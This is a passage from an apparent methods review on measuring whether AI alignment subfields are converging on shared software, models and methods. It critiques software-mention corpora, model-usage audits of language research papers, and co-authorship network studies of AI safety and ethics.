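| CORD-19 Software Mentions | 77,000 | COVID-19 | 558,792 |
| CZ, open-access part | 3.9 million | Biomedicine | 19.3 million |
| CZ, publishers' part | 16.8 million | Mixed, mostly life science | 48.2 million |
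| OpenDORS | 2.7 million | Biomedicine, physics, mathematics, computing | 236,368 |

The CZ tagger has an F1 score of 0.92 on Softcite, the corpus it was trained on. F1 combines precision, the share of tagged mentions that are correct, with recall, the share of true mentions that are tagged. Precision was lower on other biomedical papers. Curators judged 79.5 per cent of the 1,000 names it extracted most often to be software, but only 69.7 per cent of the top 10,000. Some of these cases are also hard for people to classify, such as BLAST, which is both an algorithm for comparing genetic sequences and a program that runs it. Agreement between the curators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.64 when they only had to separate software from everything else, and 0.50 when they also had to distinguish finer types such as algorithms and databases.

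Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Don't mention it*, checked samples from two of the corpora by hand. In CORD-19 Software Mentions, 69 of 150 mentions (46 per cent) did not refer to software. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 54 per cent, which is the share that did refer to software. In CZ Software Mentions, 23 of 100 were not software, even though the sample included only names that curators had approved. But Druskat and colleagues drew one mention per name, so an obscure acronym counted as much as SPSS. The error rate over all mentions is probably lower, since the most common names are the least ambiguous.

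The links were worse, with 36 of 55 sampled single-target links in CZ Software Mentions (about 65 per cent) leading to the wrong software. Istrate and colleagues had reported much better results from their own check of 50 links, with 27 correct, 3 wrong and 20 unclear. Nearly all the unclear ones led to GitHub. Of the 15 links to other indexes, 14 were correct. Together, the two checks suggest trusting links to package indexes and treating automatic GitHub matches as guesses. A wrong link doesn't affect a count of tools if the name is right, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to see which version of a library each laboratory ran, or which other libraries it needed.

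Taggers lose more accuracy when applied to a new discipline. *Making Software FAIR* (Knoth, Romary and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 paper by Lopez and colleagues for a drop of around 20 points in F1 on a new scientific domain. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (Abu Ahmad, Abdulla and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in SOMD 2025, a competition in which six teams built systems to find software mentions, their attributes and the relations between them. The best score was 0.89 on text like the training data and 0.63 on text from a different source. The organisers' baseline fell from 0.80 to 0.49.

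A fall of this size need not ruin a measurement of convergence. If a tagger misses a third of all mentions at random, each tool loses about a third of its mentions and the shares hardly change. Errors distort the shares when they favour some names over others. A tagger trained on biomedicine might recognise "TransformerLens", which looks like a product name, but always miss "nnsight", which has no capitals and looks like a typo. The count would then show a community with one standard library when it had two. Anyone who applies a tagger to alignment papers should therefore check its recall separately for each major tool, because a good average can hide these gaps.

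### A map of software across science

In *The software space of science*, Wu and Murray (2026) used CZ Software Mentions to study how disciplines differ in the tools they choose and whether those choices are settling. Their method could, with some changes, be applied to the subfields of alignment.

To clean the data, they kept names that curators had marked as software and merged variant spellings with a hand-made table, which left 5,208 tools in 1.34 million papers. They then matched papers to disciplines by DOI and excluded those they could not match. For the main analysis, they kept the 520 tools with more than about 990 mentions each between 2004 and 2021.

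Popularity alone shows little about a discipline, since nearly everyone uses R or Excel. Wu and Murray therefore borrowed an index from trade economics, revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which compares a tool's share of mentions within a discipline with its share across all disciplines:

RCA = (mentions of the tool in the discipline / all mentions in the discipline) / (mentions of the tool everywhere / all mentions everywhere)

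Suppose that interpretability papers contain 100 tool mentions, 30 of them of TransformerLens, and that evaluation papers contain 200, including 6 of TransformerLens. TransformerLens accounts for 30 per cent of mentions in interpretability and 12 per cent overall (36 of 300), so its RCA in interpretability is 30 / 12, or 2.5. It accounts for 3 per cent of mentions in evaluation, so its RCA there is 3 / 12, or 0.25. Wu and Murray say that a discipline specialises in a tool when the RCA is above 1.

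They then connected tools that the same disciplines specialise in. The strength of a connection is the smaller of two probabilities: that a discipline specialising in the first tool also specialises in the second, and the reverse. The network fell into eight groups of tools. Some served particular kinds of biological research, such as evolutionary genomics. The largest, with 133 tools, held general software for computing and statistics, and computer science specialised almost entirely in tools from that group. A map drawn from biomedical papers thus shows fine distinctions within biology but almost none within computing, where alignment research would fall.

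Wu and Murray measured how concentrated each discipline's specialised tools were across the eight groups by summing the squared shares in rolling five-year windows. The median rose from 0.39 to 0.55 in the natural and health sciences, from 0.66 to 0.78 in the physical and technical sciences, and from 0.78 to 0.94 in the social sciences and humanities. Disciplines also kept more of their specialised tools from one window to the next. Wu and Murray conclude that disciplines are settling on common sets of tools. They cannot tell whether researchers use these tools because they are better or because switching is difficult.

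The method may account for some of the measured stability. Consecutive five-year windows share four years of papers, so their results overlap considerably, and as the literature grows, random variation moves fewer tools back and forth across the threshold of 1. Changes in the mix of topics can also look like changes in researchers' habits. Chemistry's concentration fell from 0.90 to 0.29 partly because inorganic chemistry, which relies on a few programs for studying crystals, shrank from 95 per cent of the chemistry papers in the data to 10 per cent. Similarly, if papers on sparse dictionary learning became more common within interpretability, the libraries used for it would gain share even if no researcher had changed tools.

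The method would need two changes before it could answer the question about alignment. First, raw shares would have to be reported alongside RCA, because RCA shows what is distinctive about a subfield and would miss a standard shared by the whole field. If all five communities gave one library 90 per cent of their mentions, its RCA would be 1 everywhere, just as if they all gave it 2 per cent. Second, the sum of squared shares should be calculated over individual tools instead of groups of tools. A sum over groups measures how varied a community's work is, not whether its members agree on tools. A subfield that specialises in one interpretability library and one that specialises in ten rival libraries would both score 1 if all the libraries belonged to one group.

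The threshold of 990 mentions would also have to be dropped, because Arb Research's catalogue for 2025 has about 800 outputs and even a library that appeared in every one would fall short. The map would not work at this smaller scale either, because with only five communities to compare, the probabilities that connect tools could take only a few values.

### Datasets and methods

In *Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts*, Tan and Duan (2026) use three labelled collections to trace the history of extracting names other than those of software. SciERC covers computer science papers. SciREX extended the task from short passages to whole documents, which matters because a paper may describe its method several pages before the table that gives its score. DMDD supplied a large number of dataset mentions from many disciplines. Another collection, GSAP-NER,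 marks machine-learning models as well as datasets, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues plan a competition around it.

These collections are closer to alignment in subject than the software corpora, but they mostly leave software out. To address this, Anjum, Maqbool and Krestel marked software and hardware in 1,128 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, in *Beyond Methods and Datasets Entities*. Many safety papers describe experiments on language models in a similar style, so a tagger trained on this collection would be a more sensible starting point than one trained on Softcite.

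Tan and Duan's system looks for datasets only in the sentences around citations. A language model extracts any dataset names from each passage and labels whether the researchers used the dataset, modified it or compared something against it. Across eight computer science topics, the system found an average of 47 per cent of the datasets listed in published surveys, and 82 per cent on the best topic. It merges names by converting them to lower case and removing words like "dataset" and "benchmark" and any text in brackets.

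Deleting bracketed text can merge entries that should stay separate. "TruthfulQA (multiple choice)" and "TruthfulQA (generation)" would become one entry, although a model chooses among given answers in the first and writes its own in the second, and the scores are not comparable. This is harmless for a search engine, but in a study of convergence it would make two groups appear to share a procedure when they share only a set of questions.

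Method names are even harder to extract, because many methods lack the distinctive name of a software library and an address where anyone can check that they exist. "Debate" and "consultancy" are procedures in scalable oversight but also ordinary English words, so a tagger has to use context to determine whether "debate" refers to an experiment or to a disagreement among researchers. A single method can also have several names. Activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a model's internal values on one input with those from another, is also called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". Comparing spellings would not connect these terms, and some researchers use them for slightly different procedures, so it isn't clear that a program should merge them.

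Papers also often describe a method without naming it. "We replaced the activations at layer 6 with those from the corrupted prompt" describes activation patching, but a search for that term would miss it. A language model could recognise the technique from the description, but this requires judging whether two procedures are the same. Those judgments need checking against human coders, and the experience with software suggests that the coders will disagree. A text-mined count of methods is best treated as a count of the terms papers use until someone has compared the procedures.

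### Citing, mentioning and using

A paper cites a tool if its reference list has an entry for the tool, mentions it if the tool's name appears in the text, and uses it if the researchers ran it. Each can happen without the others. A paper may mention nnsight only to explain why the researchers didn't use it. Researchers who train a sparse dictionary with SAELens, which runs on top of TransformerLens, also use TransformerLens but may not mention it.

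Citation counts miss much software use. In Druskat and colleagues' CZ sample, 32 of the 63 mentions from 2016 or later gave only the software's name, with no reference, address or developer. When researchers do cite software, they often cite a paper about it. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) describes lme4, a statistics package whose citations were divided among more than ten publications and other items, so counting citations to any single one would find only about half. Databases lose some of the remaining citations. Schindler (2025), in a doctoral thesis on software mentions, found that databases store software citations in unsuitable formats.

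Mockus also compared measures of a tool's importance. He linked public code repositories to two bibliographic databases and counted how many other projects depend on each piece of scientific software. This count correlated only weakly with stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects (a rank correlation of 0.36). Its correlation with citations varied with how he matched software to papers. It was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for 137 repositories that papers named, and 0.13, clearly above zero, for 1,067 repositories that listed a publication of their own. The difference is small, but it is a reason to be careful about matching. Ranking alignment libraries by citations, mentions or dependencies might produce different orders without any of them being simply wrong.

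Download counts, the most accessible usage figure for a Python library, record installations rather than users. An automatic test server may reinstall a library every time a programmer changes a line of code, and a large computing cluster may install it hundreds of times for one experiment. A rise in downloads can therefore reflect more computing by the same few users. Usage figures will also partly reflect the habits of coding agents if these agents tend to pick the library that appears most often in their training data. Mockus cites a census in which agents' share of code contributions, within the projects that used them, rose from 1.6 to 6.7 per cent in a single quarter.

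Downloads and stars can still show when a library became popular and whether a rival overtook it, but not which subfield its users work in. Only mentions in papers, or a survey, can distinguish a tool that all five communities use from one that interpretability researchers use very heavily.

### What a search of alignment papers would miss

The existing corpora are of little use for studying alignment research. The original CZ data end in 2021, and the expanded edition, *CZ Software Mentions* (2024), adds biological and medical papers from the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv and the archive Europe PMC. OpenDORS is closer in subject, because about nine tenths of its references come from arXiv, but its arXiv papers also stop in December 2021, before TransformerLens appeared in 2022. Researchers would need to build a new corpus, and Arb Research's catalogue would be an obvious place to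 start.

A study of alignment research would have to include forum posts deliberately. Wu and Murray dropped every paper without a DOI, and the same rule would remove nearly everything on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. There is no technical reason to exclude posts. They are web pages, which software can read more easily than PDFs, and their authors tend to link directly to the code, so there is no need to guess which repository a name refers to. Systems that look only at passages around formal citations would still fail, however, because a hyperlink is not a citation marker. Leaving the forums out would remove some interpretability updates but much of the conceptual work.

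Unnamed software is a harder problem. Large AI companies have internal tools, and a paper may report only that the team used "our internal evaluation pipeline". OpenDORS also excludes closed software. Suppose that of 100 evaluation papers, 40 name library A, 10 name library B and 50 name nothing. Library A has a share of 80 per cent among the papers that name a library. Its share of all the papers could be anything from 40 per cent, if none of the 50 that name nothing used it, to 90 per cent, if they all did. A study that reports only the 80 per cent will exaggerate standardization if the papers that name nothing come mostly from companies with their own tools. Reporting the number of papers with no named tool is easy and lets readers work out the range.

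A search for software names also misses software that a paper identifies only through a citation. "We follow the setup of [12]" may mean that the researchers downloaded the code from reference 12 and ran it unchanged, which is about as close as two groups can come to sharing a procedure. A language model could check the cited paper for a repository, but the wording may not show whether the researchers ran the same code or imitated the design.

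Agent foundations poses a different problem, because most of its papers use no software worth recording. If a study drops papers without tools, the few theorists who ran a simulation will represent the whole community. If it keeps them as zeros, theory will look unstandardized even if theorists share definitions and styles of proof. Wu and Murray warn that disciplines that seem to have few tools in their own results may simply be poorly covered by the data. Within alignment, a software count can compare interpretability, evaluation and the experimental part of scalable oversight, but agent foundations and conceptual work should be recorded as "not applicable".

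Even in the experimental subfields, software is harder to count than AI models. Papers often omit the library they used, but they usually name the model they studied because readers couldn't interpret the results without it.

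## Model counts: which AI systems papers run their experiments on

Two research groups that try different interpretability methods on the same AI model can compare their results fairly directly, because the model's training, size and quirks are the same for both. Any difference in results probably comes from the methods or from how the groups applied them. If the groups also use different models, they need further experiments to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Researchers may choose the same model to make results comparable, but they may also choose it because it is cheap, accessible or familiar, and a count of model names can't distinguish between these reasons.

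### Why researchers choose the same models

Some overlap in the models that papers use is deliberate. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts its public leaderboard with four open-weight models, including GPT-2 Small, which interpretability researchers had already studied extensively. Anyone with a new method can run it on those models and compare scores.

Price explains other choices. *TriEval* (2026), a study of bias, toxicity and truthfulness, tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku. The three open-weight models were prominent and free to run through a hosting service, and Claude Haiku was the cheapest Claude model. Another group with a small budget might well choose similar models without having heard of *TriEval*. The study left out GPT-4 and GPT-5 because an earlier benchmark had already covered GPT models. Researchers can coordinate by avoiding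 models that others have already tested, but this would look like divergence in a count of the models each paper used.

Access narrows the choice further. According to *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, researchers who used closed models (available only through a provider's interface) did almost nothing with them except prompt them. Most studies that retrained a model or examined its internals needed the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed only Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having released the weights of frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had released the weights of weaker models. For Anthropic, it listed no released weights, only employee-level access for one outside researcher. Interpretability researchers outside the companies therefore have fairly few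 models to choose from.

### An audit of language research

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) audited model use in 74,029 ACL Anthology papers published between 2018 and June 2026. They removed the bibliographies and instructed Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, to list every model in the remaining text that each paper's researchers had run, including baselines but not models they had only cited. Each entry had to include a short quotation containing the model's name.

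This produced 689,588 mentions of models. The team merged spelling variants such as "GPT 4o" and "gpt-4o" but kept separate models that differed, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They then used rules to sort the names into closed models, open-weight language models and older pretrained models such as BERT. A paper counted once for each type, however many models of that type it used.

Dong and colleagues checked all 425 models extracted from a sample of 100 papers against the PDFs and found an average accuracy of 94.6 per cent. They then repeated the full extraction with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B. The two extractions agreed 96.7 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). These results are much better than those of the software taggers on unfamiliar fields. But a check that starts from the extracted names is better at catching false entries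 than missed ones, and two language models given the same prompt may miss the same names.

Among papers published since 2023, 47.8 per cent used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6 per cent used an open-weight language model. The table gives the main developers' shares within each type over the whole period. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Type | Developer | Papers | Share of papers using that type |
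|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | OpenAI | 19,619 | 95% |
| Closed | Google | 4,793 | 23% |
| Closed | Anthropic | 3,383 | 16% |
| Open-weight | Meta | 15,126 | 66% |
| Open-weight | Alibaba | 8,788 | 38% |
| Open-weight | Mistral AI | 5,359 | 23% |
| Open-weight | Google | 4,372 | 19% |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek | 3,815 | 17% |

All other closed-model providers together appeared in 1,716 papers. If they count as one provider, the effective number of closed-model providers is about 2.1, which is very concentrated. Use is less concentrated by individual model, so two researchers who both use OpenAI models may well have no model in common. The most common model name, GPT-4, appeared in 6,513 papers, which is 32 per cent of the papers that used a closed model from the three big providers and about 15 per cent of all papers since 2023.

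Grouping models by size also overstates how much papers agree. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44 per cent of the open-weight mentions with a known size. Memory is a likely reason. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end consumer graphics card, whereas a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140. But this size class includes Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and many others, so the figure is better evidence that papers had similar computing budgets than that they used the same model.

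The audit also doesn't record what researchers used a model for, so a paper that studies GPT-4o counts the same as one that only uses it to grade another model's answers. Studying the same model is a different kind of agreement from using the same grader. This distinction matters a good deal in alignment research, because evaluators often use one model to judge another, and debate experiments need models as both debaters and judges.

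### What the audit's Gini measures

Dong and colleagues also report Gini coefficients, which measure how unequally the credit for papers using a given type of model is spread across institutions, not how unequally researchers use different models. They divide one unit of credit for each paper among its authors and then among their affiliations. For each type of model and each year, they add up each institution's credit from papers that used that type and calculate the Gini across all institutions that published that year.

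If ten universities each published ten papers and all 100 papers used GPT-4o, the Gini coefficient for papers per university would be 0, even though all the papers depend on one model.

For closed models, the coefficient fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026. This means that closed models spread to more institutions, which is closer to convergence than to divergence. It does not mean that researchers moved away from a few dominant models. The coefficient may not fall much further, because some institutions publish far more than others. For BERT-era models, which are cheap to run, it has stayed near 0.81 since 2018. For open-weight models above 70 billion parameters, it was still 0.90 in 2026, as one would expect if fewer institutions can afford to run them.

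### Unnamed and retired versions

Papers that name the same closed model may have used different versions of it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-4o had three dated versions and that the default could change with each release. It also cites a finding that performance at identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

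Papers rarely give enough detail to rule this out. In the ACL audit, only 14 per cent of 56,359 closed-model mentions specified an exact snapshot (a dated, fixed version). Dong and colleagues could link another 58 per cent to a release through a family name such as "GPT-4", and could not date the rest. The date of an experiment might help identify the version, but papers often omit that too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine and law, and found that only 18.4 per cent of the full texts stated when the researchers ran the tests.

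A count overstates convergence when papers omit model versions, and understates it when spelling variants of the same name are missed. Suppose ten safety papers report results for "GPT-4o" without giving the version, and five used the May 2024 version, three the August version and two the November version. The effective number of models is 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6, but a count of names would show one model.

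Providers also withdraw old versions. They usually deprecate a model, or announce that they will stop serving it, some months before shutting it down. By 24 June 2026, 71.6 per cent of the papers that used a closed model from the big three relied on at least one deprecated version, and 34.3 per cent on at least one that the provider had shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from the big three had been shut down. OpenAI had scheduled further shutdowns for 23 October, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the share of papers relying on a shut-down version is probably higher now.

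Dong and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, because they could not trace names like "ChatGPT" to a version. But the figure for deprecated versions could be too high, because the audit applies a model family's retirement date to papers that name only the family. GPT-4o's versions had no shared retirement date. OpenAI had announced an end date for the May 2024 version but none for the August and November versions. GPT-4o appears in 6,502 papers, so how the audit handled the name could noticeably change the figure.

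If ten safety papers tested attacks on the same version of GPT-4, their results may be comparable, but once OpenAI shuts that version down, nobody outside the company can test a new attack on it for comparison. Open-weight models remain available for testing as long as someone keeps a copy. They have a milder reporting problem, since 19 per cent of open-weight mentions in the Anthology gave no parameter count.

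### How model use varies by country and year

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles from all sciences and found 157,446 papers since 2023 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Trained classifiers separated model names from other meanings of words like "Gemini", separated use from mention, and removed statements in which authors disclosed using AI for writing help.

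Dunivin then separated papers that used one family of models, such as GPT or Llama, from papers that used several. Researchers who compare many models will naturally include the popular ones, so the single-family papers are better evidence of preference. GPT's share of these papers fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026, while that of Alibaba's Qwen rose to 22.0 per cent. Because each paper uses only one family, the published shares give a rough estimate of the effective number of families, which was about 1.5 in 2023 and just under 4 in 2026. Science as a whole has become less standardized on this measure.

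Open-weight families accounted for 44.0 per cent of single-family papers in 2026, but their use varied greatly by country. After adjustment for date and research field, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. In 2026, 37.1 per cent of their papers used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no observed link to China. Other open-weight models were less common in the Chinese institutions' papers, at 15.0 per cent compared with 18.5 per cent, which suggests that a general commitment to openness does not drive the choice. Dunivin cannot separate the effects of price, performance, language and institutional support. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40 per cent of the 2026 papers that relied only on Qwen.

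The ACL audit also shows national differences in the use of closed models. Since 2023, 25 per cent of papers from France have used one, compared with 56 per cent from the United States and 64 per cent from Singapore. Two alignment subfields whose authors work in different countries could therefore favour different models even if neither had its own methodological customs.

Researchers also move on from popular models sooner than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models across 108,514 citing papers. With each later year of release, models reached peak use 27 per cent sooner and stayed above half that peak for 23 per cent less time. The analysis had to exclude models that were still gaining users, which may exaggerate the trend a little. Pooling five years of papers could therefore make a subfield look fragmented even if its researchers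 agreed on one model each year.

### What closed models can support

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining how they work. Versions are one problem. Another is that a commercial product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, so an outsider can't tell which component produced a given behaviour. Closed products also return little more than text. Researchers can't read the model's internal values or its full list of next-word probabilities, which makes mechanistic interpretability impossible. Even open weights may not be enough to study how training produced a mechanism, which can require the training data or intermediate versions of the model.

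*Modelpedia* (2026) used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of these findings were correlational. Most of those that came from interventions inside a model or from direct observation concerned models with public weights.

The argument has exceptions that matter for safety. One successful jailbreak proves that a product can be jailbroken, whatever its components are. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such existence proofs and for studies of how deployed products affect people. They also allow that researchers could evaluate a complete product if providers kept its versions stable. To find out whether the public is at risk, an evaluator should arguably test the product with its filters on. But ranking five closed products by safety doesn't show which company trained the safest model. A company's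 own staff also have its models' weights, so a few interpretability researchers may be able to study models that most others can't.

These constraints limit how similar two subfields can become. If half of all model uses in safety evaluation involve closed models and interpretability researchers use no closed models, the overlap between the two subfields cannot exceed 0.5. A low overlap may therefore reflect what each group needs from a model, even if both would be willing to use the same one.

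### Subtracting the baseline

As with benchmarks, a model can become more common in alignment papers because it is becoming more common in research generally. The counts for language research provide a baseline to subtract from the alignment counts. The difference is evidence of convergence specific to alignment only if it grows over time.

The following figures are hypothetical. They assume 100 papers per subfield in each year, and much larger comparison groups.

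| Share of papers using the model | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A in safety evaluation | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Model A in comparable language research | 25% | 43% | +18 |
| **Excess for model A** | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Model B in interpretability | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| Model B in comparable language research | 4% | 3% | −1 |
| **Excess for model B** | 16 | 32 | +16 |

Model A gained more users among alignment researchers than model B did, but nearly all of its growth matches the general trend. Its increase beyond that trend was 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero because the margin of error with samples of this size is about 13 points. Model B's increase beyond the trend was 16 points, large enough to suggest that interpretability researchers were settling on a model that other researchers had little interest in.

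The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Meta's models appear in roughly 36 per cent of Anthology papers since 2023, but in 66 per cent of those that used any open-weight language model. If 60 per cent of interpretability papers used a Meta model, the subfield would be 24 points above the first figure and 6 points below the second. The second comparison is fairer, because interpretability requires weights. The year also matters, because the share of papers at the three main language conferences that used an open-weight language model rose from 23 per cent in 2023 to 88 per cent in 2026. A good comparison would also match papers by country and by the number of models tested, since a paper that tests ten models is more likely to share one with any other paper.

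Subtracting a baseline works poorly when the baseline is already near its maximum. OpenAI's share among closed-model papers is 95 per cent, so alignment papers could exceed it by at most 5 points, even if alignment researchers had deliberately agreed to use OpenAI's models. The correction also addresses only why papers share a model. Two safety papers that test the same version of the same model are easier to compare, whether the researchers chose it for a scientific reason or because it was cheap.

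There appears to be no audit of alignment papers comparable to the one for language research, with a checked extraction and separate figures for each subfield. A forum post, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, comes close. It uses a dataset built from the 2023 to 2025 editions of Arb Research's review to examine whether safety research needs frontier models or whether theory and older models such as GPT-2 are enough. That question is about how capable the models are, so the answer wouldn't show whether researchers use the same ones. They could all use older models but choose different ones.

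The material for a proper count already exists. The analysis *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* retrieved the full text of about 2,300 safety papers from machine-learning conferences. Dong and colleagues needed about 90 hours, including failed runs, on a single high-end processor to extract models and affiliations from the whole Anthology. At that rate, the safety papers would take about three hours. Sorting them into subfields and choosing a fair comparison group for each would be harder. A conference sample would still omit most forum posts.

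## Citation networks and coded samples that compare communities

Bibliometric studies show how research communities relate to one another, which counts of tools and models do not. They record who writes with whom, who cites whom and whose papers use similar words. But researchers can work together, cite each other and share a vocabulary without sharing a method. The largest bibliometric study relevant to alignment covers 6,442 papers, while the study that comes closest to comparing research practice across sub-areas has so far coded only ten.

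### What a link records

In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. In a citation network, the points are papers, and lines join them through their references. CSET's *Exploring clusters of research in three areas of AI safety*, for example, groups publications into clusters by their citations and maps how strongly the clusters cite one another. Text clustering groups papers without using links between them. A language model turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups papers whose numbers are close.

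Coauthorship, citations and shared vocabulary can all closely link researchers who use different methods. A philosopher and an experimenter may write a paper together because neither could do the other's part. Two groups may cite the paper that first proposed debate and then score their judges in incompatible ways. Abstracts about jailbreaks share much of their vocabulary, even when the papers define a successful attack differently. Links can also be missing where methods agree, since two laboratories may run the same patching experiment with the same library and never cite each other.

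A network could still help study convergence if it included data about methods. One could check, for instance, whether co-authors from different subfields share more tools than researchers who have never worked together. Nobody appears to have done this for alignment.

### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, studies how far AI safety has separated from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased hiring software. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues for machine learning, language research, and ethics or safety. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias".

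On 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the lists caught 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matching papers and discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. The paper reports the agreement between annotators as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is 111 divided by 120, with no correction for chance.

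Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by its keyword matches: pure safety if all were safety terms (2,874 papers), pure ethics if all were ethics terms (2,959), and mixed otherwise (609). They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. Their author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, of whom 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. About half of these authors had therefore used both vocabularies, although the field is supposedly divided. Stray matches probably inflate that share, because the keyword lists include general words such as "testing" for safety and "transparency" for ethics.

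The study's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same group. The figure was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure can exceed both because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but lowers both groups' figures. For every ten collaborations between the groups, there must have been about 28 within safety and 21 within ethics, so about 49 of every 59 collaborations, or 83 per cent, were within a group.

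This arithmetic has no third group for mixed authors, yet the calculation can't simply have excluded them. By definition, a pure safety author has no paper in the collection with an ethics term, and so can't have co-written one with a pure ethics author. Without the mixed authors, the two groups would have no links. Presumably the calculation assigned each mixed author to one side, though the paper doesn't give a rule for this. Its statement that four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is therefore too strong.

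Judging the 83.1 per cent figure requires knowing what chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller compared it with networks in which they shuffled the authors' labels, and with networks in which they rewired the links but kept each author's number of links. They report that the result was highly significant in both comparisons but do not state the expected percentage, which can be estimated from each group's share of the link ends. Safety authors account for about 56 per cent and ethics authors for 44 per cent, so random pairing would put 0.56² + 0.44², or about 51 per cent, of links within a group.

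Even that benchmark is probably too low, because co-authors' labels partly come from the same papers. Suppose we labelled every paper safety or ethics by tossing a coin, and each author wrote three papers and took the label that at least two of them had. If two authors share one of their three papers, each has a 75 per cent chance of getting that paper's label. Their labels will match 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), although nobody has chosen a collaborator by field. Shuffling authors' labels removes this effect, which exaggerates the contrast with chance. It would be fairer to shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

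The study's second network avoids the problem because it joins papers that share an author, and each paper's label depends only on its own words. In that network, 71.2 per cent of links stayed within a field, compared with about 52 per cent expected by chance under the same estimate. This is better evidence of a real divide, although a smaller one than the headline suggests.

### How few people carry the links

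To measure how many people connect the two fields, the study also traces the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counts how many chains pass through the best-connected authors. The top 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the chains, and the top 5 per cent were on 88.1 per cent. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, even in the version published in July 2026, but the detailed results are for authors.

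These numbers are much less striking beside those from the comparison networks. With shuffled labels, the top 1 per cent of authors were still on 52.9 per cent of the chains and the top 5 per cent on 86.4 per cent. In any network with a few prolific collaborators, most chains pass through those people, whether or not the chains cross between fields. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the share carried by the original top 1 per cent fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. This was inevitable because those removed included the original top 1 per cent, and the same happened in the comparison networks.

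The distances between researchers also show a less clear split than the paper's term "schism" suggests. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, which is below the 21.5 per cent expected if labels were random but above the 15.0 per cent for pairs within ethics. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair was no longer statistically significant.

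Other researchers have studied the same kind of data and emphasised connection. *What holds AI safety together*, a forum post by social science doctoral students, analyses 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 that the students hand-picked to represent what practitioners see as the canon. Over 95 per cent of the 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network. This is a weak test of how connected the field is, because one shared author is enough to connect two groups of any size, and these papers average at least nine authors. A commenter also pointed out that a selection of 200 would miss many papers from fellowship programmes, whose mentors often work at other institutions.

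The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but remain autonomous. This description is useful because it separates cooperation from agreement on method. Researchers with several affiliations made up less than 10 per cent of all authors, but over 60 per cent of the top quarter when authors were ranked by how much they connected others. They could carry methods between institutions, but the network can't show whether they do.

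### What the two labels hide

The safety–ethics study shows almost nothing about divisions within alignment research because it labels the whole field "safety". Its safety keywords include "mechanistic interpretability", "red teaming", "scalable oversight" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to accept correction). A paper co-written by an interpretability researcher and an evaluator would therefore count as a safety–safety link, just like a paper co-written by two interpretability researchers.

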